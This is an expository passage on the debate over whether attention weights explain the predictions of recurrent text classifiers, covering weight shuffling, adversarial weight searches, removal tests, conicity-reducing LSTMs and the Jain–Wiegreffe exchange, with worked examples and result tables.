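In the simpler procedure, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a text's attention weights across positions and passed the new weighted sum of the same states to the output layer. They repeated this 100 times for each text and took the median TVD between the new predictions and the original one.

For "superb acting, slow", the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can be ordered in six ways, which give logits from 0.4 to 1.6. The median TVD over the six orders is about 0.10, and the prediction is always positive.

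Shuffling changes where the weights go but not how large they are, so it can't do much to a text whose weights were nearly equal to begin with. More exactly, write s_t for the contribution θ · h_t and s̄ for the average contribution. Over all possible orders, the logit has mean s̄ and variance

[1 / (T − 1)] × Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)² × Σ_t (s_t − s̄)²

The variance is small if either the weights or the contributions are nearly equal. Nearly equal weights make a pale heatmap, from which readers would infer little. The interesting texts have a large weight but a small change in output, so the plots show the median TVD against the largest weight in each text.

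There were many such texts. In the film review, the median change was 0.006. The review has about 50 words, so a random shuffle nearly always moves the largest weight from "waste" to another word, and evidently this typically has little effect on the prediction. One likely reason is that LSTM states resemble one another, so it hardly matters which one gets the most weight. Another is that the prediction is confident. Moving a logit from −6 to −4 changes the probability by only 0.016, so TVD can be tiny even when the context vector changes a lot.

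### Where shuffling does change the prediction

One exception is the Diabetes task, in which the model reads a hospital discharge summary (1,858 tokens on average) and decides whether it has the diagnosis code for diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed the output a lot when the model predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease and that the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight. The average correlation between weights and gradients (Kendall's τ) was lower for the positive class (0.38) than for the negative class (0.47), even though the weights mattered more for the positive class.

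Question answering on CNN news articles is another exception. The model must choose the person or thing that fills a gap in a sentence about the article, and shuffling the weights strongly affects its answers. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) repeated the shuffling with similar recurrent models and measured accuracy, which shows how large the difference is.

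| Dataset | Input | Accuracy with the model's weights | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | one text | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| IMDb | one text | 90.7% | 85.6% |
| AG News | one text | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Yelp (review ratings) | one text | 66.7% | 58.9% |
| SNLI | two sentences | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| MultiNLI (as SNLI, but with more varied texts) | two sentences | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| CNN | article and question | 63.4% | 8.6% |
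| bAbI (simple stories, one relevant fact) | story and question | 96.1% | 28.3% |

On SNLI and MultiNLI, which have three possible labels, the model did no better than guessing after shuffling. Shuffling hurt translation even more. On one English–German dataset, it lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 1.6. Accuracy is less sensitive than TVD because it doesn't change when the top label stays the same, but a fall from 63% to 9% is large even by that measure.

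Vashishth and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of texts. With one text and a fixed query, they argue, the attention formula reduces to a gate, a learned factor that scales each state up or down, and the weights "cannot be interpreted as attention". With two texts, the weights on one depend on the other. But a gate can still decide the outcome. In Diabetes, a one-text task, shuffling the weights matters whenever the answer is yes. The pattern seems to depend more on whether the evidence is in a few states or many. In question answering, it is usually in a few. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that question-answering models tend to attend to the answer itself where it occurs in the passage. If changing the weights makes the model lose that information, it can't give the answer.

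Vashishth and colleagues also showed people 100 examples with the model's own weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For IMDb, the top words were relevant in 84% of the original examples and 12% of the shuffled ones, yet the share of correct predictions fell only from 91% to 84%. For bAbI, it fell from 98% to 24%. So the weights on an IMDb review can look plausible even when the prediction hardly depends on them.

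### Searching for the most different weights

A random shuffle is a mild test, since it doesn't look for weights that preserve the output. The other procedure does. For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for k alternative sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, as far as possible from the model's own weights α̂ and from each other:

maximise Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1 / (k(k − 1))] Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i

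Here ŷ is the original prediction and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction with the i-th alternative. The second sum keeps the search from returning the same alternative k times. The tolerance ε is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has many possible answers, so small changes to each can add up.

A hard limit is awkward for gradient-based optimisation, so in practice they replaced it with a penalty:

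(500 / k) Σ_i max(0, TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the tolerance ε and steep outside it. With a single alternative, exceeding ε by 0.0014 would cancel the largest possible gain in JSD. After the search, the output layer runs again on the unchanged encoder states with each alternative set of attention weights. The text's score, called the ε-max JSD, is the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within ε.

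In the three-word example, the search wouldn't find very different weights. With ε = 0.01, the most distant weights leave out "slow" and put about 0.27 on "superb" and 0.73 on "acting", for a JSD of 0.13. On the real datasets, the search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. In the eight printed examples, one for each of eight datasets, the new weights change the output by between 0.001 and 0.006. A large weight in the original made distant alternatives only slightly harder to find. Every dataset had texts where one word dominated the original weights but a very different set of weights gave the same output.

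Diabetes was again the exception. The JSD was low when the model predicted diabetes and high when it did not.

### Why the search succeeds so often

Some simple arithmetic, which the paper doesn't go into, accounts for much of this. With two labels, two words are enough to reproduce any logit L. Choose a word u whose state contributes more than L and a word v whose state contributes less, and give u the weight

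w = (L − s_v) / (s_u − s_v)

and v the rest. If the contributions are 4 and 1 and the logit is 1.6, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If neither word had much weight originally, the JSD is close to its maximum. A review of 179 tokens will usually contain such a pair, whatever the model was doing. High JSD on long texts with two labels is therefore weak evidence about any particular model.

Confident predictions make the search even easier. If the original output is 0.01, any output from 0 to 0.02 is within the tolerance, so the logit can be anything below about −3.9. But if the original output is 0.5, the logit has to stay within 0.04 of zero.

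The same arithmetic explains the Diabetes results. Suppose one word contributes 10, every other word contributes −3, and the logit is 5. Then any weights that reproduce the logit must put 8/13, or about 62%, on that one word, so the search can't shift this weight to other words. If the note doesn't mention diabetes, nearly any weights will give a confident "no". A heatmap for such a note has no particular word to highlight, so I think it is a mistake to count these notes against attention as one would count the film review.

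More labels make the task harder, since the weights must then preserve all the differences between logits, not just one. This may be part of why question answering does so badly under random shuffling. A deliberate search can still succeed there, though some of the successes are less striking than they sound. In a bAbI example from Jain and Wallace, John travels to the garden, then Sandra travels to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The model attends to the garden in Sandra's sentence, and the alternative attends to the garden in John's, with a change in output of 0.003. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, uses the example to show attention shifting to an irrelevant word with almost no effect. But that word is also the right answer, so a model that simply copied whatever word it attended to would answer correctly with either set of weights. The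 example would be informative if John had gone somewhere else, such as the kitchen.

### Two caveats from Jain and Wallace

Jain and Wallace caution that the model's scoring function might rate the alternative weights as very unlikely. The search doesn't prevent this, because it treats each text separately and never uses the scoring function. How much this matters depends on how one interprets a heatmap. If it is taken to mean that the output required these weights, one counterexample refutes that, wherever the alternative weights came from. If it is taken to mean something about what the model might have done instead, weights that the model could never compute are irrelevant. Wiegreffe and Pinter start from this point when they reply that attention weights are not free-standing.

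The other caveat is that a prediction may have several valid explanations. If a review calls a film both "terrible" and "a waste of time", either phrase is enough to justify a negative prediction. Moving the weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, and neither heatmap is wrong. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight both phrases, but they grant that someone else might be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

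This second caveat seems to me the more damaging, because it challenges premise 1. That premise assumes that if something explains an outcome, the outcome would have been different without it, which is false whenever a backup would have produced the same outcome. The alternative weights show that the original ones were not necessary, but not that the model reached its answer by some other route, since the context vector it used was the average with the original weights. In the later exchange that Jain and Wiegreffe recount, Jain accepted that several valid causes can exist and asked whether attention shows which one the model used. That is a better question, but we can't answer it with either shuffling or the adversarial search.

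### Removing weights until the decision changes

*Is Attention Interpretable?* uses a weaker standard, that the weights correctly rank the encoder states by importance. To test this, Serrano and Smith set some of the weights to zero, rescale the rest so that they sum to 1 again, and rerun the output layer on the same states. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way it never did in training.

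The tests used four datasets with five or ten labels each. The labels were question topics for Yahoo Answers and ratings for IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words of a text. Others followed the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, and for these the tests covered only the final attention layer, which weights sentences.

The results of removing one weight at a time were moderately good for attention. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But the effects were often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted label for about 84% to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because attention in these models usually covers ten sentences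 or fewer. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence, for example when a question about sport mentions sport more than once, so the remaining sentences can still support the prediction when one is removed.

So they went on to remove weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the predicted label changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared four:

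- random order
- attention weight
- the gradient of the top label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

In a two-label model with the encoder states fixed, the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention weight α_t is θ · h_t. Multiplying this gradient by the weight gives α_t (θ · h_t), the term that position t adds to the logit. The attention weight is only one factor of this term, so it doesn't determine the term's size or sign on its own.

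The sign matters a lot in this test. If the weights in the running example are changed to 0.4 on "superb", 0.15 on "acting" and 0.45 on "slow", the logit is 0.9, so the review still counts as positive. Removing words in order of attention takes out "slow" first, which makes the prediction more positive, and then "superb", which leaves only "acting" and a prediction that is still positive. If the order follows the gradient instead, "superb" goes first, the logit drops to −0.5, and the label changes after that single removal.

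Ranking by attention usually required fewer removals than random order but more than ranking by the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, texts where the gradient required fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of attention and the gradient often required slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone.

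How far this counts against attention is debatable. The gradient ranking is computed from the probability of the predicted label, which is also what the test measures, while an attention weight can be large because a state pushes against that label. Serrano and Smith admit that their definition of importance is strict in this way and that one could credit attention for finding states that push towards any label. They use the gradient ranking only to prove that smaller sets exist and don't treat it as the true ranking.

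One result in their appendix favors attention for the top item, which is where a heatmap reader mostly looks. Removing the top item by attention changed the label more often than removing the top item by gradient in 14 of 24 models (the 16 above and 8 with no encoder). The gradient's advantage comes from texts where several items must be removed to change the label. But removing the top item by attention multiplied by gradient changed the label more often than removing the top item by attention in all 24 models. *Reading Why* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer, where deleting the word with the most attention changed the decision in 31% of cases, against 38% for the word with the highest product. This test deleted the word itself, so the states changed too. Still, multiplying an attention heatmap by a gradient seems to be the easiest way to improve it.

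The other main finding was that, in models with one attention layer over hundreds of words, a very large share of the words often had to be removed before the label changed. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median text lost all or nearly all of its words first. A softmax typically gives a few words high weights and the rest very low ones, so a reader sees only a few words highlighted, even though the decision can stay the same without them. Mohankumar and colleagues got the same result with ordinary LSTMs on several other datasets, though not in question answering, where the label changed quickly. They also point out that late changes are natural in some tasks. To judge whether two questions are paraphrases, for example, a model has to process both in full, and no short list of words would be a good explanation.

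Late label changes are a problem for short explanations in general, and Serrano and Smith attribute much of the problem to the encoder mixing information across words. They compared recurrent encoders with convolutional encoders, which take in only two neighbours on either side, and with models that had no encoder. Labels changed much sooner with the convolutional encoders than with the recurrent ones, and sooner still with no encoder. On Amazon reviews with no encoder, even under the worst of the four rankings, only 12.4% of texts needed more than half of their words removed before the label changed. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better.

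## When encoder states are alike, the weights matter little

Many predictions barely change when the attention weights are shuffled, perhaps because the encoder states of an LSTM resemble one another. If all the states in a text are nearly the same vector, every weighted average of them is also close to that vector, so the output layer receives almost the same input whatever the weights are.

### Averages of similar vectors

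A weighted average always lies among the vectors it averages, such as on the line between two of them or inside the triangle formed by three. So two context vectors built from the same states can't be further apart than the two most distant states. Likewise, the logit always lies between the smallest and largest contributions θ · h_t.

Suppose the states in "superb acting, slow" have contributions of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5 instead of 3, 1 and −1. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then give a logit of 1.63, or a probability of 0.836. Putting all the weight on "superb" raises the probability to 0.846, and putting it all on "slow" lowers it to 0.818. All other weights give a probability between these two. With the original contributions, the same two choices of weights gave 0.95 and 0.27.

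With a tolerance of 0.01, an adversarial search can also move further from the model's own weights. It could previously reach a JSD of only 0.13, but now it can put all the weight on "acting", which gives a JSD of 0.34.

### How alike LSTM states are

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the resemblance with conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text:

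conicity(H) = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄), where h̄ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

Conicity is 1 when all the states point the same way. Across 14 tasks, the average conicity of a left-to-right LSTM's states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions in the same space. The random value falls as texts get longer, because T random directions in a space with many dimensions have a conicity of about 1/√T. It is 0.25 on the short sentences of SST and 0.02 on hospital notes.

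The encoder states lie in a cone that is not very narrow, though Mohankumar and colleagues describe it as narrow. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees from the mean, and a cosine of 0.43 to about 65 degrees. If the states have equal length, the average cosine between two of them is roughly the square of the conicity. For IMDb, where the conicity is 0.69, that average is only 0.48. Moving all the weight from one such state to another could change the context vector a lot.

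Moderate similarity between states matters more when several states share the weight, because averaging partly cancels their differences but keeps what they have in common. Suppose ten words of a 179-word review share the weight equally, and every state has length 1. With a conicity of 0.69, the mean of all the states has length 0.69, and randomly shuffling the weights typically gives a context vector about 0.22 from that mean. With a conicity of 0.08, the mean has length 0.08 and the typical distance is 0.31, so the context vector depends mostly on which ten words get the weight.

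The weights can matter even when conicity is high, because conicity doesn't account for the states' lengths or for which direction the output layer uses. Two states that point the same way can have contributions of 3 and 1 while conicity is exactly 1. Or suppose the states are (10, 3), (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the output layer uses only the second number. Conicity is 0.99, but the contributions are 3, 1 and −1, as in the original example, so the weights matter just as much. The Diabetes dataset may be a real case of this. Its conicity is 0.61, but Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the weights changes its positive predictions a lot.

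### Forcing the states apart

If similar states make the weights unimportant, then making the states less similar should make the weights matter. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes a provisional state ĥ_t in the usual way, then subtracts whatever that state has in common with the sum of the earlier states:

h_t = ĥ_t − [(ĥ_t · m_t) / (m_t · m_t)] m_t, where m_t = h_1 + … + h_{t−1}

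Each new state is then at right angles to the sum of the earlier states, though not necessarily to each one. For T states of equal length, this rule alone brings conicity down to 1/√T, about the value for random directions. The LSTM's internal memory does not go through the subtraction, so information about earlier words can still reach later states.

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary update and adds a penalty to the training loss:

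loss = −log p(correct label) + λ · conicity(H)

The penalty weight λ was 0.1 for SNLI, 0.2 for CNN and 0.5 for the other datasets. The table gives accuracy, with conicity in brackets. The "no mixing" model has attention but processes each word separately.

| Dataset | LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8% (0.68) | 80.0% (0.20) | 80.1% (0.28) | 80.1% |
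| IMDb | 89.5% (0.69) | 88.5% (0.08) | 88.7% (0.18) | 88.3% |
| Amazon | 93.7% (0.50) | 92.9% (0.05) | 93.0% (0.16) | 87.9% |
| Diabetes | 92.3% (0.61) | 92.0% (0.08) | 87.1% (0.12) | 85.4% |
| SNLI | 78.2% (0.56) | 77.0% (0.12) | 76.5% (0.27) | 75.4% |
| bAbI, two relevant facts | 40.1% (0.48) | 40.2% (0.05) | 56.1% (0.21) | 33.2% |
| CNN | 63.1% (0.45) | 58.2% (0.06) | 54.3% (0.07) | 37.4% |

Most of the drops in accuracy are small, but accuracy on CNN falls 5 points with the Diversity LSTM and 9 with the Orthogonal LSTM. On SST and IMDb, the altered LSTMs do about as well as the model with no mixing, so someone who wants readable attention weights for those two tasks could leave out the encoder. The altered LSTMs are more useful on tasks such as question answering, where accuracy depends on context.

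Shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more in both altered models than in the ordinary LSTM. Removing states, starting with those that had the most attention, also changed the decision sooner, so the states with the most attention now included some that the decision depended on.

Part of this sensitivity follows from the penalty. On the task of deciding whether two Quora questions are paraphrases, the Diversity LSTM's conicity was 0.04, far below the 0.30 for random directions. If the states had equal length, equal weights would give a context vector only 4% as long as a single state, leaving the output layer with little signal. A model trained this way needs uneven weights to make a confident prediction, so one would expect shuffling them to do damage.

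Comparing the weights with other measures of importance is a less circular test. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, so the order of unimportant words affects it less than it affects Kendall's τ. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on 13 of the 14 tasks, for example from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews. On SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

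They also trained a separate network to select a short set of words from which each classifier could still predict well. On SST, the selected words received 35% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 62% of the Diversity LSTM's, although the Diversity LSTM's set was shorter. On Amazon, they received 35% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 40% of the Diversity LSTM's, but they made up 16% of the text for the first model and 24% for the second, so relative to their number they received less attention in the Diversity LSTM.

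### Punctuation and human preference

The ordinary LSTM gave a surprising amount of attention to punctuation.

| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention, LSTM | Share of attention, Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| Quora paraphrases | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% |

Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the states summarise the context instead of representing their own words. In a left-to-right LSTM, the state at a final full stop can contain information from all the preceding words. A large weight there may be useful for the prediction, even if it looks wrong in a heatmap. With the Diversity LSTM, adjectives received about 49% more attention on the sentiment datasets, which is desirable when the task is to judge a review.

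Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models on 200 texts from each of four datasets, with three people judging each text. They preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap in 72% of cases on Yelp, 62% on SNLI, 88% on the Quora task and 99% on the bAbI task with one relevant fact.

These are results about plausibility, since the judges could not see which words the model had used.

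### Tying each state to its word

The diversity penalty makes states differ, but it doesn't require each state to represent the word at its position. An encoder that stored each word in the next word's state could have very low conicity, and its heatmaps would all be off by one word.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) attribute the weak link between a state and its word to the training objective. A classifier's loss rewards only the right label, so nothing makes the state at "slow" retain information about "slow". In his doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, Tutek (2022) distinguishes two ways the link can fail. In "lateral information leakage", content from neighbouring states overwhelms the word's own, and in "vertical information blockage", the LSTM's gates erase information about the word.

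Tutek and Šnajder started from Jain and Wallace's bidirectional LSTM and tried four changes. Here e_t is the word embedding at position t:

- Concatenation joins e_t to the state, which becomes a longer vector.
- A residual connection adds e_t to the state.
- Tying adds the penalty (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖² to the loss, where δ sets its strength.
- Masked-word training hides 15% of the words and also trains the encoder to predict each hidden word from the state at its position.

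The last two are the word-level objectives. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, and in brackets the points lost when the weights are shuffled. All the models in the table use additive attention.

| Dataset | Base model | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
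| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Tying made the model more sensitive to shuffling on every dataset and lowered F1 by about one point or less. Some of the largest drops from changing the weights probably exaggerate the effect. With tying and dot-product attention, equal weights reduced F1 on Anemia from 91 to 0. That can happen if every text falls just on the negative side of the decision boundary, even if no probability changes much.

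Concatenation guarantees that each state contains its word, but it made little difference outside 20 Newsgroups. The residual connection had similar results, although it greatly increased the estimated mutual information between states and embeddings (how much one reveals about the other). For frequent words on SST, this rose from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than with tying. Retaining the word is therefore not enough, because the output layer can still rely on content from the rest of the text, and with concatenation it can ignore the embedding altogether. Tying also discourages the state from including that other content, because anything added to the state moves it away from the embedding.

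### What each state would predict alone

Tutek and Šnajder split the logit into contributions, as in the three-word example, to see why the weights had mattered so little. They converted each contribution into a probability, which is the prediction the model would make if the corresponding encoder state had all the weight. With contributions of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, each state alone would give a prediction close to the final one.

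Much the same pattern appeared in a real SST sentence. In the base model, most words had nearly the same probability as the final prediction, including words with no sentiment of their own. With tying, neutral words stayed close to 0.5. The average per-word probability fell from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News.

This measure avoids both of conicity's limitations because it uses the contributions themselves. It also fits the shuffling results somewhat better. Mohankumar and colleagues found almost the same conicity on SST and IMDb, but in Tutek and Šnajder's base models, shuffling lowered scores by 5 points on SST and 13 on IMDb. The per-word probability was lower on IMDb (0.63), so individual states there were further from giving the full prediction on their own. The fit is imperfect, since scores on 20 Newsgroups fell by 14 points despite a high per-word probability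 of 0.81.

The problem was worse in a preliminary experiment with three LSTM layers instead of one, where shuffling the attention weights lowered the base model's score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDb. With tying, shuffling still lowered the scores by 13.9 and 21.3 points, but on IMDb the effect of tying was half as large as with one layer. Tutek and Šnajder warn against reading much into these figures, since they reused the settings they had chosen for single-layer models.

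They also found that shuffling had no effect when the weights were all equal. Dot-product attention always ended up with equal weights when the query had its default starting values, and larger starting values fixed this. Insensitivity to shuffling therefore doesn't prove that the states are alike.

### A later test with saliency methods

If attention weights matter little because the encoder states are alike, changing the states might help other explanation methods too. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, applied the conicity penalty and tying to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, then used average Pearson correlations to measure how well four saliency methods agreed with one another.

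| Model and dataset | Base | Conicity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying improved agreement in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Jukić and colleagues tried. The conicity penalty had mixed results, particularly with DistilBERT, so making the states differ seems to be less reliable than keeping them close to their words. Both changes could lower F1. Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that stayed within 3 points of the base model's F1 on validation data, and tying lowered the BiLSTM's F1 by 3 points on the IMDb test data.

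Agreement between the methods rose for texts of every level of difficulty. Perhaps unexpectedly, it was lowest for texts that the model learned easily, and higher for texts whose predicted label kept changing during training. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the right label that small changes to the input barely affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure.

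They acknowledge that agreement can't prove faithfulness, because nobody knows the true importance of each word. Neely and colleagues had already questioned whether any one method can be the standard for judging the others. Agreement can also rise without the methods explaining the original model any better. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give identical scores for a linear function if they use the same baseline. If tying pushes a network towards simpler behaviour, the methods will agree more because the new network is easier to explain.

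### What a repaired model explains

The experiments are good evidence that similar states are one cause of insensitivity to the weights, because very different changes to the states had the same effect. The experiments don't isolate that cause completely, since retraining also changes the weights, and shuffling does more damage to uneven weights than to nearly equal ones. Mohankumar and colleagues partly allowed for the unevenness by comparing texts with similar maximum weights, but the other study reported F1 losses without adjusting for it.

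These methods do not make the original model's heatmaps better explanations. Suppose a hospital already uses an LSTM classifier and wants to know why it flagged a patient. Retraining it with a diversity penalty or tying produces another model, and the new attention weights describe that model. If the old model's states were so alike that its weights hardly affected the output, that is still true of the model that flagged the patient. A hospital that hasn't chosen a model yet could reasonably prefer one trained with either method, especially if it is only slightly less accurate.

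Sensitivity is a weaker property than faithfulness. With the repairs, a change in the weights can change the answer, but the repairs do not ensure that the largest weight belongs to the state with the largest effect, or even to one that supports the prediction.

Changing the weights directly may not help either. Meister and others found that training attention to be sparse, so that only a few words have any weight, generally reduced its correlation with other explanation methods, according to a survey of the debate by Bibal and colleagues. A sparse heatmap is easier to read, but each highlighted state can still contain information about the rest of the text.

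Tutek and Šnajder claim that their changes improve faithfulness, not that they guarantee it. But they define faithful weights as those that fall mostly on the words a human reader would judge relevant to the decision, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The further tests Tutek and Šnajder recommend, on datasets where people have marked the relevant words, would also measure plausibility.

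## The objection that weights are computed from the states

Researchers who shuffle attention weights, search for very different ones or set the largest to zero overwrite values the model computed from its encoder states. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that such experiments show little about the original weights. One of their arguments concerns where attention weights come from, and the other concerns what an explanation has to rule out.

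### Weights as the product of a trained scoring function

In the first argument, an attention distribution is "not a primitive", which means that it does not stand on its own as a part of the model. The steps are roughly these:

1. An attention weight is a candidate explanation because the model's scoring function, trained together with the encoder and the output layer, computed it from the states.
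2. Shuffled and adversarial weights do not come from the scoring function.
3. They are therefore not candidate explanations, and their existence doesn't cast doubt on the model's own weights.

Jain and Wiegreffe recall an early slogan for this argument, "Counterfactual Distributions are not Counterfactual Weights", where "weights" means trained parameters. A counterfactual distribution is a different set of attention weights over one text, whereas counterfactual parameters would make a different model, which has to produce attention weights for every text.

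A short derivation shows how far hand-set weights can depart from anything a scoring function could produce. Suppose the states at positions i and j are identical, so that h_i = h_j. The score depends only on the state and the query Q, so

φ(h_i, Q) = φ(h_j, Q)

and therefore

α_i = exp(φ(h_i, Q)) / Σ_s exp(φ(h_s, Q)) = exp(φ(h_j, Q)) / Σ_s exp(φ(h_s, Q)) = α_j

Scoring functions of this kind give identical states equal weights, whatever their parameters. If the weights on three words are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first two states are identical, a shuffle can turn the weights into 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which no such function could produce from the same states.

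An adversarial search can exploit identical states even more easily. If h_i = h_j, the context vector contains (α_i + α_j)h_i, so only the sum of the two weights matters. Changing the weights to 0.8, 0 and 0.2 gives a JSD of 0.17 from the original weights and exactly the same output.

Identical states do occur in one of Jain and Wallace's models. In the simple encoder, which doesn't mix words, every "the" in a review has the same state and must get the same weight. In a BiLSTM, two occurrences usually have different states. With dot-product attention, the ratio of their weights is

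α_i / α_j = exp((h_i − h_j) · Q / √m)

so the weights are close to equal unless the states differ along the direction of the query.

The argument works well against one of Jain and Wallace's claims, that adversarial weights are "equally plausible explanations for the same output". If no scoring function could have produced the weights, they can hardly explain what the model did. But the shuffling experiment also measures how much the output depends on where the weight goes, which doesn't require the new weights to explain anything. If a prediction stays the same when most of the weight moves from "waste" to another word, it is insensitive to that move, whether or not the model could have made it.

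### An explanation or the explanation

The other argument is that existence does not entail exclusivity:

1. People who show a heatmap offer it as an explanation of the prediction, not as the only one.
2. A second explanation that fits the same prediction doesn't make the first one false.
3. Alternative weights therefore don't refute the heatmap.

An attention heatmap can be read as a report of the weights that went into the context vector or as an explanation of why the model made its prediction. If it only reports the weights, it is correct by construction, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Many different weights may be compatible with the same output, but this doesn't matter for a report because nobody has to infer the weights from the output. It does matter if the heatmap is supposed to explain the prediction. Similarly, suppose a commuter takes the bridge to work and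 arrives at nine, but would also have arrived at nine through the tunnel. She did take the bridge, but she didn't arrive at nine because she chose it over the tunnel.

Wiegreffe and Pinter recognise that the argument depends on what one wants from an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, and the way to test them is to ask human judges, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

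However, Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention doesn't show how it gets from inputs to outputs. Exclusivity is then a reasonable requirement, but the rival weights must be ones that a model can produce, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival models.

### Jain's reply

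Much of this exchange took place in blog posts in 2019. Pinter published an early version of the argument on Medium, and Jain answered with "Some clarifications regarding Attention is not Explanation". Jain and Wallace then revised their paper and thanked both critics in it for their comments.

According to Jain and Wiegreffe's summary, Jain admitted that he and Wallace had not made clear enough their assumption that any explanation must be faithful. He also agreed that the proper unit is the attention model, not the heatmap. But he asked why, in that case, people show heatmaps for a handful of examples.

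Anyone who rejects hand-set weights because they are separated from the scoring function faces a similar difficulty with heatmaps, which also display weights without the function that produced them. A heatmap shows the weights for one text, but not how they would have changed if a word had been different. The plots by Yang and colleagues of the weight on "good" at each review rating come closer to describing the function because they cover many texts.

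A single heatmap could still be informative if someone had already studied how that model's weights vary and what effect they have, but few heatmaps come with such evidence. A doctor can learn from one blood test in the same way, because earlier research has shown how the reading varies with disease.

Jain's other question, which of several valid causes the model used, can be answered fairly well at the level of states if the model has one attention layer. Suppose a review contains "terrible", "waste" and "film", whose states contribute −4, −4 and 0 to the logit before weighting, and the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The logit is −3.6, so the probability that the review is positive is 0.03. Swapping the weights on "terrible" and "waste" does not change the logit, so the swap would count as a success in an adversarial search.

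Philosophers of causation have a standard way to handle backup causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a gunman who kills a victim while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The death doesn't depend on the first gunman in the ordinary sense, since the victim would have died anyway. But if one holds fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot, the death does depend on the first.

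The same test works on the review. If the weight on "waste" stays at 0.1 and all the weight on "terrible" moves to "film", the logit rises to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. If the weight on "terrible" stays at 0.8 and the weight on "waste" moves to "film", the probability rises only to 0.04. So the model relied mainly on the state at "terrible", even though "waste" could have replaced it. Attention alone gives this answer here only because the two states contribute equally per unit of weight. In general, one also needs to know the contributions, and because each state mixes information from several words, the answer is about states rather than words.

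The two sides ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) summarises Wiegreffe and Pinter's position as a warning against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to test attention separately for each task. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe jointly held that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under some conditions.

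### The demand for surgical interventions

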